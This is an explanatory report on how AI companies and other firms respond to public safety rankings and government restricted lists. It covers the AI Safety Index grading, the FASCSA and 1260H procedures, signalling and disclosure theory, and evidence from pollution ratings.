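# How companies respond to public safety rankings and restricted lists

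## What safety rankings and restricted lists are, and what they do to a company

Outside groups publish safety grades for AI companies, and governments keep lists of technology companies that some buyers, suppliers or investors must avoid. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gave the American AI company xAI an F for its safety practices. In March 2026 the Pentagon told its contractors to stop using products from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in defence work.

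The F grade is not binding, so xAI's existing customers were free to stay after it was published. The order against Anthropic has legal force, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September 2026. The grade and the order also concern different things, since Anthropic has the highest grade in the same index that gave xAI an F.

A safety ranking is a public grading or ordering of companies by their safety practices, published by a body that cannot itself restrict them. A restricted list is a government list of companies that some or all buyers, suppliers or investors are barred from dealing with. The term also covers powers that officials use against one supplier at a time. A designation is the official act that places a company under such a restriction.

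### How a ranking comes about

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows the usual steps in some detail, because the Institute publishes its method and evidence along with the grades. Its staff chose nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities), existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They gathered model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and press reports up to June 3, 2026. They also e-mailed each company a 35-question survey on matters companies seldom disclose, such as protection for whistleblowers and outside testing before a release. Five of the nine replied.

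Seven academics and policy specialists read this material and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best, without a fixed weighting of the indicators. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades, using the American scale on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

The published scores suggest that a company earns a letter grade only when its average reaches that grade's full value, so a small change in score can change the grade. xAI averaged 0.65, and a D- starts at 0.7. Each domain counts for a sixth of the average, so a rise of a third of a letter in one domain would have added about 0.05 and brought xAI to the threshold. xAI also failed to return the survey, for the first time since the index began, and answering it is one of the 37 indicators. Nobody outside the panel can know whether a reply would have changed the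 grade.

The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and that outsiders have trouble distinguishing poor disclosure from poor practice. A company can therefore gain marks by publishing more. The web page for the Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists ways for each company to raise future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some are modest, such as having Z.ai, a Chinese developer, write and publish a whistleblower policy. But the list also includes much larger changes, such as taking away the power of OpenAI's leadership to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

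The difference matters because of signalling cost, which is what a company gives up to make a claim about itself believable. A signal is costly if a company without the claimed quality would lose too much by copying it. Almost any company can publish a policy without giving up much. Giving up the power to overrule its own safety reviewers could make a company miss a launch date, and a company that cared little for safety would have more launches at risk.

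Rankings can also share indicators. The Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that ranks those frameworks itself, so a thin framework can lower a company's score in both rankings.

### How a designation comes about

The statute behind a designation sets out what an official must find, whom the official must notify and where the company can appeal. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, has the most detailed procedure. It lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier of information technology from that agency's purchases, but only after the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend it. The agency notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to object. The agency head must then find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect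 national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must inform Congress.

In an urgent case, the agency may act before hearing from the company. The Pentagon did this with Anthropic, according to the National Law Review. The agency must review each exclusion every year and may not exclude a supplier solely for being foreign-owned.

FASCSA also offers a wider route, in which an interagency council recommends an order and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence issues it. Acting together, the three can bar a supplier from the whole government. The U.S. Code provides that the council should, where practicable, describe steps the supplier could take that might lead the council to withdraw its recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to challenge either kind of action in the D.C. Circuit, the federal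 appeals court in Washington. Under the U.S. Code, no other court may hear the claim except the Supreme Court on review. The judges may read classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

Section 3252, which the Defense Secretary and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use, has fewer procedural requirements. The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* calls for a similar written finding and a notice to Congress, but it gives the company no advance notice and no period to reply. Until December 2024 the official also needed a joint recommendation based on an intelligence risk assessment. Congress replaced that with a duty to consult "procurement or other relevant officials". But Section 3252 is also narrower. It covers only national security systems and the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them, while FASCSA's wording is "any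 person". The courts that ruled on Anthropic's two designations reached opposite results largely because of this wording.

The third American instrument is the 1260H list, on which the Pentagon names what it calls Chinese military companies. The Pentagon must by law publish it every year until the end of 2030. A company qualifies if it does business in the United States and either has ties to the Chinese military or contributes to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of drawing private industry into defence work. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a reason for listing each company, usually in a sentence or two, and invites companies to request reconsideration with evidence.

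A company can also sue in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging agency decisions. The *National Defense Supply Chain Integrity Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from November 2025, would exempt 1260H listings from that law.

### The main instruments

The table lists these alongside the Commerce Department's Entity List and two other rankings, one from Stanford University and one from Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media and technology for families.

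| Instrument | Who issues it | What it claims | What it forbids, and to whom | How a company gets off it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | How good the company's safety practices are, from A+ to F | Nothing | No removal procedure; a new grade comes with the next edition, about twice a year |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models | How much the company discloses about its models | Nothing | No removal procedure; a new score comes with the next edition |
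| AI risk ratings | Common Sense Media | How risky a particular product is, chiefly for children and teenagers | Nothing | The company changes the product and the reviewers reassess it |
| 1260H list | Pentagon | The company has ties to China's military or defence industry and operates in the United States | The Pentagon may not buy from it directly since June 30, 2026, or indirectly from June 30, 2027 | Request for reconsideration, yearly revision of the list, or a lawsuit |
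| Entity List | Commerce Department, through an interagency committee | The company acts, or may well act, against United States security or foreign policy interests | Exporters may not send it controlled items without a licence | Written petition; the committee must agree unanimously |
| Section 3252 | Secretaries of Defense, Army, Navy and Air Force | An adversary could subvert a national security system through the company's product | The department may exclude the company from contracts and subcontracts for such systems | The section sets out no procedure; the official can reverse the decision or a court can set it aside |
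| FASCSA | An agency head, or the Homeland Security, Defense or intelligence chief | Someone could sabotage or manipulate information technology through the company's product | Agencies may not buy from it, and contractors may not use its covered products in performing affected contracts | Yearly review, withdrawal of the order, or a petition to the D.C. Circuit |

The 1260H bans in the table come from Section 805 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 (the text is on Wifcon, a website on federal contracting). They bind only the Defense Department, and the indirect ban exempts components, as a law-firm note on JD Supra points out. According to *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese Military Companies” List* (2026), a client note from the American law firm Morrison Foerster, a listing does not by itself stop anyone else from trading with the company.

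Several of these lists concern national security or loyalty, and have little to do with whether a product is safe. The Pentagon said it listed Alibaba because the company is affiliated with China's industry ministry and with the Chinese body that supervises state-owned enterprises. It listed the robot maker Unitree partly because Beijing had named the firm a "Little Giant", a title for promising specialist manufacturers. The Pentagon did not allege in its notice that Unitree's robots are dangerous to use.

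Strategic concerns can also affect which companies are listed. *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Pentagon posted a version of the list in February 2026 without two Chinese memory-chip makers and withdrew it within minutes. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that officials feared the omission would strengthen the two firms against American and South Korean rivals. Both were back on the list in June.

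Alibaba appears in both a safety ranking and a restricted list. The Institute marks down its cloud division for having no published safety framework. Publishing an excellent one would presumably raise the division's grade, but it would not change the Pentagon's reason for listing Alibaba.

### Two routes to harm

Reputational harm is a loss of trust among customers, partners, investors or staff, whether or not income has fallen. Financial harm is lost contracts, revenue, funding or share value. A ranking doesn't prohibit anything, so it can cost a company money only if readers act on it. A restricted list can cut off sales directly, but much of its effect may still come from damage to the company's reputation. O'Keeffe describes the 1260H list as having few immediate legal consequences while serving as a warning to American investors and a sign that harsher trade restrictions may follow.

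The first route turns into the second when customers leave before any rule requires it. Anthropic's position shows how this can happen. The standard contract clause bars contractors from using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review points out that this wording does not settle whether the ban covers a personnel or accounting tool that runs on Claude and supports the contract only indirectly, or a third-party program that contains Claude. Meanwhile, contractors are being asked to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. A firm whose staff and software serve both federal and private clients can pay to separate the two, or it can drop Claude everywhere. The Review expects some firms to drop it, and Anthropic would then lose private business that the ban never covered.

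Something similar is happening with the 1260H list. The indirect ban does not begin until the middle of 2027, but the Pentagon official Michael Cadenazzi has already told industry that "people need to get ahead of it", as quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD issues guidance as ban on Chinese companies takes effect* (2026). In June 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster was advising defence contractors to confirm that they buy nothing from a listed company. This advice goes further than the ban, which exempts components. This evidence does not show how many customers listed companies have lost, and law firms have their own reasons to recommend caution. But a contractor that keeps a doubtful supplier risks making a mistake, often for little gain.

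Lawmakers can also use a list in other laws. The BIOSECURE Act restricts federal dealings with certain biotechnology firms, and Congress considered a version that would have covered every company on the 1260H list, including those outside biotechnology. The final text narrowed this, according to JD Supra's *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE*. A listing can also affect companies that are not on the list. The Pentagon listed TP-Link Technologies, a Chinese router maker. TP-Link Systems, a Californian company with the same brand, had to explain publicly that the listing did not apply to it.

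Still, reputational harm does not always lead to financial harm. Anthropic's reported valuation passed $900 billion after the Pentagon excluded it. Alibaba's American-traded shares fell only about 1% on the day of the June listing, although investors had already seen its name in February.

### What a company can do about it

Graders hope that companies will respond by improving. For example, the Institute finds no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI could build one. An easier response is gaming, which means raising the score without improving the safety it is meant to measure. Outsiders can have trouble telling the two apart. Meta's written whistleblowing policy scores reasonably well, but the Institute also reports that the company enforces a non-disparagement agreement and suppresses dissent in other ways. Meta may have written the policy for the graders, but it is equally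 possible that the policy is sincere and managers ignore it.

A company on a restricted list may have no useful way to improve. A Chinese manufacturer cannot easily end its dealings with its own industry ministry. Anthropic could have conceded, since its dispute with the Pentagon began when it refused to drop contractual limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. But the Institute advises Anthropic to establish stronger safeguards on military use, so a concession that satisfied the Pentagon would probably have lowered its score in the index.

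A company can instead dispute the method. It could object, for example, that one of the index's indicators rewards companies for endorsing an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute itself, that calls for prohibiting superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. John McEntee, a former White House official who lobbies for the Chinese technology company Tencent, criticised the 1260H list by arguing that, by the Pentagon's logic, Ford and General Motors would count as American military companies.

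Lawsuits are mainly an option for companies on government lists, because a safety grade involves no official order that a court could set aside. The Pentagon released its list of 188 entities on June 8, 2026, and by the next day one of them had filed a complaint seeking removal, according to Mondaq's *US Department of War Expands Section 1260H List* (2026).

Others lobby, though a new rule on defence contractors' lobbyists has made that harder for listed companies. The withdrawn February list gave them about four months' warning. The June version was substantially the same, except that the two chipmakers were back on it, so whatever the companies tried in those months changed little.

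A company could also, in principle, get off the 1260H list by selling its American business, or by separating it so thoroughly that the listed parent no longer operates in the United States. The list covers only companies that operate there, and the Pentagon removed ten entities in 2026 because, according to Morrison Foerster, they did not. Restructuring would be costly for a firm with many American customers, and the Pentagon would have to be convinced that the separation was real.

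Finally, a company can withhold cooperation or ignore the ranking or list altogether. The four companies that did not return the Institute's survey, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are also the four lowest in its index. Not responding may have lowered their grades, but a company with little to report also has little reason to respond. It is harder to tell whether a company is ignoring a list. None of the companies that Bloomberg contacted on the day of the June listing commented immediately, but a company that says nothing to reporters may already be preparing a legal complaint.

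## What economic theory predicts about a company's response

A badly rated company can improve, game the score, contest the rating or ignore it, and outsiders often struggle to tell which it is doing. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, usually involving job applicants, borrowers or sellers of consumer goods. In each case, one side knows its own quality and the other has to guess. The examples below use invented numbers, in arbitrary units of money, to show which comparisons matter.

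### When a safety measure tells companies apart

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains how employers could learn about applicants' ability from their education, even if education did nothing for productivity. Employers cannot observe ability before they hire, but they can observe schooling. Schooling is informative if it takes able applicants less money, time and effort overall. If it took the same from everyone, all applicants would get the same amount of schooling and employers would learn nothing from it.

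His example has two groups of workers, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. A level of education y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a certain threshold and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold then raises a worker's wage by 1. The less productive workers won't get that much education if the threshold is above 1, because it would cost them more than they gain. The more productive workers will if the threshold is below 2. At any threshold between 1 and 2, therefore, only the more productive workers reach it, which confirms the employer's belief that those who do are worth 2 and the rest are worth 1.

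The same condition applies to safety measures. For example, an outside audit that can delay a product launch might cost a safe company 10, because the company already does most of what the auditors want, and cost an unsafe company 40 in repairs and missed launch dates. The reward is the extra business a company wins by convincing customers that it is safe.

| Reward | Safe company's net gain (cost 10) | Unsafe company's net gain (cost 40) | Who adopts the audit |
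|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | -5 | -35 | Neither |
| 25 | 15 | -15 | Only the safe company |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | Both |

Customers can tell the companies apart only when the reward is between 10 and 40. If the reward is below 10, even the safe company won't pay for the audit. If it is above 40, the unsafe company will pay for it too, and customers who notice this will stop treating the audit as proof of safety.

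If a written pledge that costs either company 5 replaces the audit, neither company signs when the reward is below 5, and both sign when it is above 5. No reward leads only the safe company to sign, however much customers care about safety.

Fifteen leading AI companies signed the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Because they all signed the same commitments, observers had to look at what each company did afterwards to tell which ones would follow through.

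A signal can also stop working as the market grows. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) states that a signal must cost the weaker sender at least as much as that sender would gain by passing for the stronger one. If the reward for seeming safe rises from 25 to 50, the audit above no longer meets this condition. Auditors could restore it by making the audit twice as demanding, which would raise the cost to 20 for the safer company and 80 for the less safe one. The same paper also considers cases in which a weak sender using AI can produce good work more cheaply than a strong sender working by hand. In such cases, readers could learn little about a company from a well-written safety framework.

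Spence assumed that education did not make workers more productive, but an audit may make an AI company's product safer. If an unsafe company spends 40 on real repairs in order to pass, customers can no longer use the audit to tell the companies apart, but the audit can still be worth having because the product is safer.

Signalling can also leave everyone worse off. In Spence's example, if half the workers belong to each group and nobody signals, everyone earns the average of 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers earn 1, and the more productive ones keep less than 1.5 after paying for their education. So a safe company may have good reason to dislike a ranking that makes it spend money on proving what it already does, and its complaints are not evidence that it has something to hide.

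Spence also distinguished signals, such as education, which the sender can change, from indices, such as age, which the sender cannot. Some facts that put a company on a restricted list, such as a Chinese manufacturer's ties to China's industry ministry, are closer to indices.

### Why silence should look bad, and why it often doesn't

In theory, readers can infer something about a company's safety from its refusal to answer a safety survey. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, sellers will reveal their quality even if no law requires it. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews this argument, which economists call unravelling.

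Suppose five companies deserve grades of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Readers know the spread of grades but not which company deserves which. If all five stay silent, readers assume each deserves a 2, the average. The companies at 4 and 3 do better by proving their grades, so they disclose. The average of the silent three is then 1, which gives the company at 2 a reason to disclose. The average of the last two is 0.5, so the company at 1 discloses as well. Only the company at 0 has nothing to gain from disclosing, and readers can infer its grade because it is the only one still silent.

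Taken literally, this predicts at least eight replies to the Future of Life Institute's survey of nine companies. The Institute received five.

The result depends on disclosure being free. Suppose answering costs a company the equivalent of 1.25 grade points. The companies at 4 and 3 still disclose. The company at 2 would be left with 0.75 if it disclosed, but if it stays silent with the two companies below it, readers will give it the group's average grade of 1. It therefore stays silent, and readers can no longer assume that a silent company is the worst. Dranove and Jin trace this threshold to work by Grossman and Hart and by Jovanovic in the early 1980s. The cost may be growing for AI companies. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary information-sharing between AI labs and the American government to fall short as transparency becomes more expensive.

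The four companies that stayed silent received low grades, which is consistent with this threshold. This is weak evidence for it, though, because not answering may itself have lowered their grades.

Several of the other assumptions that Dranove and Jin list are doubtful here:

- Readers must notice that a company is silent and draw the right conclusion. A customer who has never heard of the index can do neither.
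- Customers must be willing to pay for more quality. Many people who choose a model on price or speed may not pay more for a better whistleblower policy.
- Quality must run along a single scale. A company can be good at preventing misuse and poor at protecting staff who speak up.
- The seller must know its own quality. No AI company fully understands what its newest model can do.

The claims must also be verifiable. The Institute cannot check them, so a careless company could exaggerate in its survey answers. Readers should then give less credit for answers, and honest companies have less reason to provide them.

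Disclosure can also hurt a whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarettes, where even the maker of a less harmful brand gains little from publicising the harms of smoking. An AI company whose model is somewhat less dangerous than its rivals' is in a similar position if the evidence would frighten customers away from every AI company.

Forcing companies to disclose creates a different problem when information is expensive to collect, because they may choose to collect less of it. A drug company that must publish every finding may run fewer studies of side effects. Similarly, an AI company that must report every dangerous capability it finds has a reason to look less hard. A ranking would encourage this if it lowered a company's grade for bad test results without lowering it at least as much for failing to test.

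### Why companies game a score

The standard explanation for gaming is the multitask model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1991. In the model, an employee divides limited effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure and pay for only some of them. If putting more effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another, the employee shifts effort to the measured tasks. The usual example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who spends less time on anything the test leaves out.

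A ranking of AI companies might measure the safety documents a company publishes but not how well it monitors its own staff's use of an unreleased model. Suppose that, without a ranking, another month of an engineer's time is worth 3 to the company if spent on documents and 4 if spent on monitoring. The company assigns the engineer to monitoring. If a ranking then adds 2 to the value of a month spent on documents, that month is worth 5, so the company moves the engineer to documents, which raises its score but makes its monitoring worse.

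Gaming in this sense can come from an ordinary staffing decision, which is one reason outsiders find it hard to prove. It doesn't require dishonesty, since the managers may believe in the documents and the documents may be accurate.

Dranove and Jin report a similar theoretical result that sellers forced to disclose one dimension of quality may invest in it and cut back on the others, leaving consumers worse off. In AI, critics call it "safetywashing" when disclosures or formal metrics create an appearance of safety but do little to improve it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses this concern and recommends tying disclosure duties to actual safety outcomes. That would help, but outcomes such as avoided accidents are much harder to count than disclosure documents.

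A company can improve the work a ranking measures without neglecting the work it doesn't. After a bad grade, for example, it might hire a second engineer to improve its documents while keeping monitoring at the same level. Some tasks also support each other. A company can't write an honest report on dangerous-capability tests without running the tests, so rewarding the report may increase the testing. Gaming should be worst where a company can produce the measured item without doing the underlying work.

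When graders combine indicators without a fixed weighting, as in the Future of Life Institute's index, a company cannot calculate exactly how much a new policy will add to its score. This makes the results of gaming the index less predictable, but it also makes it harder for a company to know which real improvements will count.

### Four ways to pay for a believable promise

Spence's condition concerns how much the sender gives up to send a signal. A promise's credibility also depends on when the sender gives this up and whether keeping the promise changes the amount. Political scientists have analysed these differences in threats and promises between states. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied their analysis to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner.

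The classification comes from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020), which crosses two distinctions: whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the cost depends on the sender following through.

| Kind of cost | When the company pays | Effect of keeping its word | AI example from the CSET report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Committing publicly to test its models |
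| Sunk costs | Now | None: the money is gone either way | Building large testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | None: the payments fall due either way | Verifying its systems continuously |
| Reducible costs | Now | It recovers some or all of the cost | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret more easily |

None of the four kinds of signal automatically meets Spence's condition that a signal cost less for a company that means to follow through than for one that doesn't. A testing facility costs about the same to build whether or not the owner means to act on the results, and a rich, careless company can afford one more easily than a poor, careful company. Tied hands come closer to meeting the condition, because a company that expects to break its promise also expects a penalty for breaking it. So do reducible costs, because a company that never follows through never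 gets its money back.

But a commitment that ties a company's hands works only if somebody penalizes the company for breaking it. In the lending model of *Hidden Commitment Power Is Powerless* (2026), a borrower who would default can make the same offer as one who would repay, and the more money the offer attracts, the more that borrower gains by defaulting. A company could abuse a safety pledge in the same way if the pledge wins customers who would stay after the company broke it.

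Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, describe two further ways such promises fail. They write about the United States reassuring its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both problems also apply to companies. The gains from breaking a promise may grow until they far exceed a penalty that seemed large when the promise was made. The government or company that made the promise may also change, because new people take charge or the same people come to want different things. Either problem could explain why AI companies have withdrawn pledges to pause.

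Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults recruited online. Each read that a fictional country had threatened war over territory and had sent a signal costing 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat. For sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs, signals costing 10 were more credible than free ones, but signals costing 2 were not. Reducible costs raised credibility even at 2. Customers choosing an AI supplier are in a very different position from people judging imaginary wars, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how they would respond. If the results carry over, a low-cost pledge should do little for a company's reputation unless keeping the pledge is the only way to recover its cost.

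The CSET report also discussed a case from the industry. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product, and the report praised this as a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting", in the words quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. The revenue that Anthropic gave up in each month of delay resembles an instalment cost. (Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and the report led to a confrontation with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.)

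Customers may now learn less about how careful a company is from its decision to hold back a product. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to release to the public. It offered the model to selected partners instead because of the model's hacking abilities, according to *The Deferral Trap* from CPPPE, a University of Maryland policy centre. By the end of that month, leading AI companies were increasingly restricting their most capable models, according to CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of an article in TIME. If careful and careless companies both find restriction sensible, perhaps because a hacking scandal would be expensive for any company, customers can no longer use it to tell them apart, though it may still prevent a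 good deal of harm.

### Choosing a response

A small model can combine these ideas to describe what a badly rated company does next. Suppose the rating will cost the company 100 in lost business if it does nothing. It compares that loss with the cost and likely result of each alternative.

Improving costs 70 and reduces the loss by 80. The cost is high because it includes delayed launches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

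Gaming costs 15 and recovers 50 of the loss if nobody finds out. If someone does, which has a 20% chance of happening, the company recovers nothing and loses another 60 in the scandal. On average, gaming saves 28 before subtracting its cost (80% of 50 minus 20% of 60).

Contesting the rating costs 20. It has a 25% chance of removing the whole loss, so it saves 25 on average.

| Response | Cost | Average loss avoided | Net gain compared with ignoring |
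|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Improve | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| Game | 15 | 28 | 13 |
| Contest | 20 | 25 | 5 |

The company narrowly prefers gaming the score to improving. If the cost of improving fell from 70 to below 67, it would improve instead. Shared testing tools could lower the cost that far, as could a competitor agreeing to a similar delay. The company would also improve if gaming cost more than 18, or if the chance of exposure rose from 20% to about 23%. A modest increase in independent checking could therefore matter more than a much harsher grade.

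The best response also depends on the size of the loss. Suppose the bad rating costs the company only 60, and each response removes the same share of the loss as before. Improving now loses 22 overall, contesting loses 5 and gaming loses 3, so the company ignores the rating. If the rating costs 200, improving gains 90 and gaming only 53. With these numbers, a company ignores the rating when the loss is small, games it when the loss is moderate, and improves when the loss is large. Other numbers would shift these thresholds or remove the gaming stage, for instance if gaming cost as much as improving.

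In the economic model, the company counts only its own losses. If an AI model helps a criminal make intimate images of someone without consent, much of the harm falls on the victim, who may never have been a customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as a reason why companies underinvest in safety. Ignoring a rating can therefore be in the company's interest even when responding to it would be better for everyone else.

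Unlike a ranking, a restricted list gives a company no score to game, and safety work may not reduce its losses. Suppose being listed costs a company 400. Improving safety costs 70 and removes only a tenth of that loss, while a lawsuit costs 20 and has a 25% chance of removing all of it. Compared with doing nothing, improving would leave the company 30 worse off and suing would leave it 80 better off on average, so it would sue even though it would probably lose the case.

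Companies can also contest a ranking or list by lobbying, which is harder to predict. A successful change to the law helps every company on the list, including those that didn't lobby, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. On the other hand, Dranove and Jin cite James Q. Wilson's argument that mandatory disclosure laws are hard to pass because their benefits are spread over millions of consumers, while their costs fall on a few sellers, who have a strong reason to oppose them. The same should hold for rules that give rankings legal force. Lobbying is therefore more likely when a rule affects a few large companies than when it affects many small ones.

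### When suing is evidence of innocence

A lawsuit is a costly signal in Spence's sense only if it burdens a guilty company more than an innocent one, where "guilty" means only that the official allegation is true. Legal fees are similar for both, so any difference must come from elsewhere, most likely the company's own records. A court may order the company to hand over e-mails and internal reports, and its executives may have to testify under oath. This is a nuisance for a company with nothing to hide but could be ruinous for one whose files confirm the allegation.

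Suppose suing costs either company 5 in legal fees, and opening its records costs an innocent company 2 and a guilty one 30. If suing convinces customers that a company is innocent, it gains 20 in business. The innocent company would gain 13 overall and the guilty one would lose 15. Only the innocent company would sue, so customers would be right to treat the lawsuit as a sign of innocence.

This no longer holds when winning is valuable in itself. Suppose removal from the list is worth 200 and the guilty company has a 20% chance of winning, since courts sometimes set aside an order for a procedural fault even when the allegation is true. Its average gain from the case is 40 and its costs are 35, so it sues even if no customer changes their mind. The innocent company has better odds, so it sues too. The same thing happens in the audit example with a reward of 50, which is large enough for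 every company to pursue.

Companies often have a lot of money at stake in disputes over government lists. Defence contractors were already moving to other AI suppliers when Anthropic said it would challenge its designation, according to *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, from the Council on Foreign Relations. A company losing customers that quickly has reason to sue whether or not the allegation is true. Anthropic's earlier refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms is better evidence of what it values than the lawsuit is, because the refusal put revenue at risk and the lawsuit is an attempt to recover it.

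How much a lawsuit exposes also depends on the type of case. When a company challenges an American agency's decision, the judges usually look at the record the agency had before it and seldom order a search of the company's files. Most lawsuits over designations therefore expose too little for the argument to hold. A defamation suit against a safety grader would expose far more, because the grader could defend itself by showing that its criticism was true and could demand the company's internal documents to do so. This exposure makes such a suit a much stronger signal, and may also explain why a poorly rated company would rather criticise the method in the press.

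If a company continues its lawsuit after a judge orders it to open its files, that is better evidence of its innocence than the decision to sue. A guilty company can file a complaint for the publicity and drop the case before anyone reads its e-mails, but it would try hard to avoid opening its files.

### Predictions

The theory gives several predictions that evidence about real companies could contradict:

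- Companies respond more when a bad rating costs them more business. If those with little to lose reform as much as those with a great deal to lose, the decision model is missing something, such as pride or pressure from staff.
- Scores rise fastest on the items that are cheapest to change. Companies publish policies well before they give up the power to overrule their safety staff, and unmeasured safety work stays flat or declines.
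- Companies that refuse to answer surveys come mostly from the bottom of a ranking, with some from the middle when answering is expensive. Frequent silence from the best companies would count against this.
- Pledges that are cheap to sign attract nearly everyone. Companies drop them when keeping them starts to cost market share, unless customers or governments punish the breach.
- Companies on restricted lists sue more often than companies with bad safety grades, and the amount of business at stake predicts who sues better than the truth of the allegation does.
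- Where a lawsuit would open a company's own records, guilty companies avoid it or withdraw early. Where the court reviews only the government's file, they sue about as readily as innocent ones facing similar losses.

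## Natural experiments in other industries: how badly rated companies behaved afterwards

These predictions are hard to test on AI companies because their safety grades are only a few years old. Polluters, mines, restaurants, surgeons and carmakers have had public ratings for much longer, and official records often show what they did afterwards.

Even with good records, a before-and-after comparison can mislead. A chemical company that gets a bad grade in 2001 and pollutes less in 2003 may have responded to the grade, or it may have closed a factory or faced a new law. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something outside the companies' control determines which of them are affected. They can then use the unaffected companies to estimate what would have happened anyway.

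### Polluters that received a poor rating

*How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) uses an expansion in coverage by KLD Research & Analytics, an agency that rates American companies for socially minded investors. KLD had covered the 500 companies in the S&P 500 share index since 1991. It added the members of two broader indexes, the Russell 1000 in 2001 and the Russell 2000 in 2003. The newly covered companies had not asked to be rated, and their pollution did not affect KLD's decision to expand.

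An earlier draft, Chatterji and Toffel's *Shamed and Able* (2007), studied 653 companies between 1999 and 2004, some newly rated and some never rated. KLD marks each company on seven environmental strengths and seven concerns, and the draft counted a first rating as poor if it contained at least one concern and no strengths. Chatterji and Toffel measured how much each company's toxic emissions changed after its first rating, then subtracted the change among companies that KLD never rated.

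Poorly rated companies cut their emissions by 0.64 more than unrated ones on a logarithmic scale. For a sizeable polluter, that means emissions about 47% lower than if it had followed the unrated companies' trend. Poorly rated companies also cut more than companies whose first rating was mixed or good. Their rate of penalties for breaking environmental laws fell to about 57% of what the unrated companies' trend implied. Regulators issue these penalties, so they are a useful check on the emissions figures, which companies report themselves.

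Companies responded more strongly when they had cheap ways to improve. In the draft, the whole effect came from companies that had been releasing more toxic waste per dollar of sales than was typical for their industry. Among cleaner companies, a poor rating made no detectable difference. Companies in highly regulated industries were also more likely to improve when rated, according to a summary of the published article, Boston College's *How firms respond to being rated*.

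The main weakness is that KLD's expansion determined which companies were rated, but not which were rated poorly. The poorly rated companies already had worse records, and some may have been rated after an unusually dirty year and then returned to normal. Chatterji and Toffel checked that emissions had been changing similarly in all groups beforehand, but they could compare only the change from 1999 to 2000. They also totaled pounds of chemicals without adjusting for toxicity, so a company that replaced a large amount of a mild pollutant with a small amount of a dangerous one would look cleaner.

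The companies had a financial reason to care about their ratings. After KLD downgraded Coca-Cola in 2006, the pension manager TIAA-CREF sold more than $50 million of its shares.

### Whether it matters that competitors are rated too

In *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (2015), Sharkey and Bromley used the same expansion to test whether a company responds more when KLD also rates its competitors. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004 and identified each company's competitors from product descriptions in annual filings. On average, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of competitors with a rating was associated with about 6.6% lower emissions.

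Companies differed widely around this average. Those with good, mixed or neutral ratings cut their emissions as KLD rated more of their competitors, whatever industry they were in. Poorly rated companies did so only in highly competitive or highly regulated industries. Unrated companies did so only in highly regulated industries, perhaps because they expected to be rated soon.

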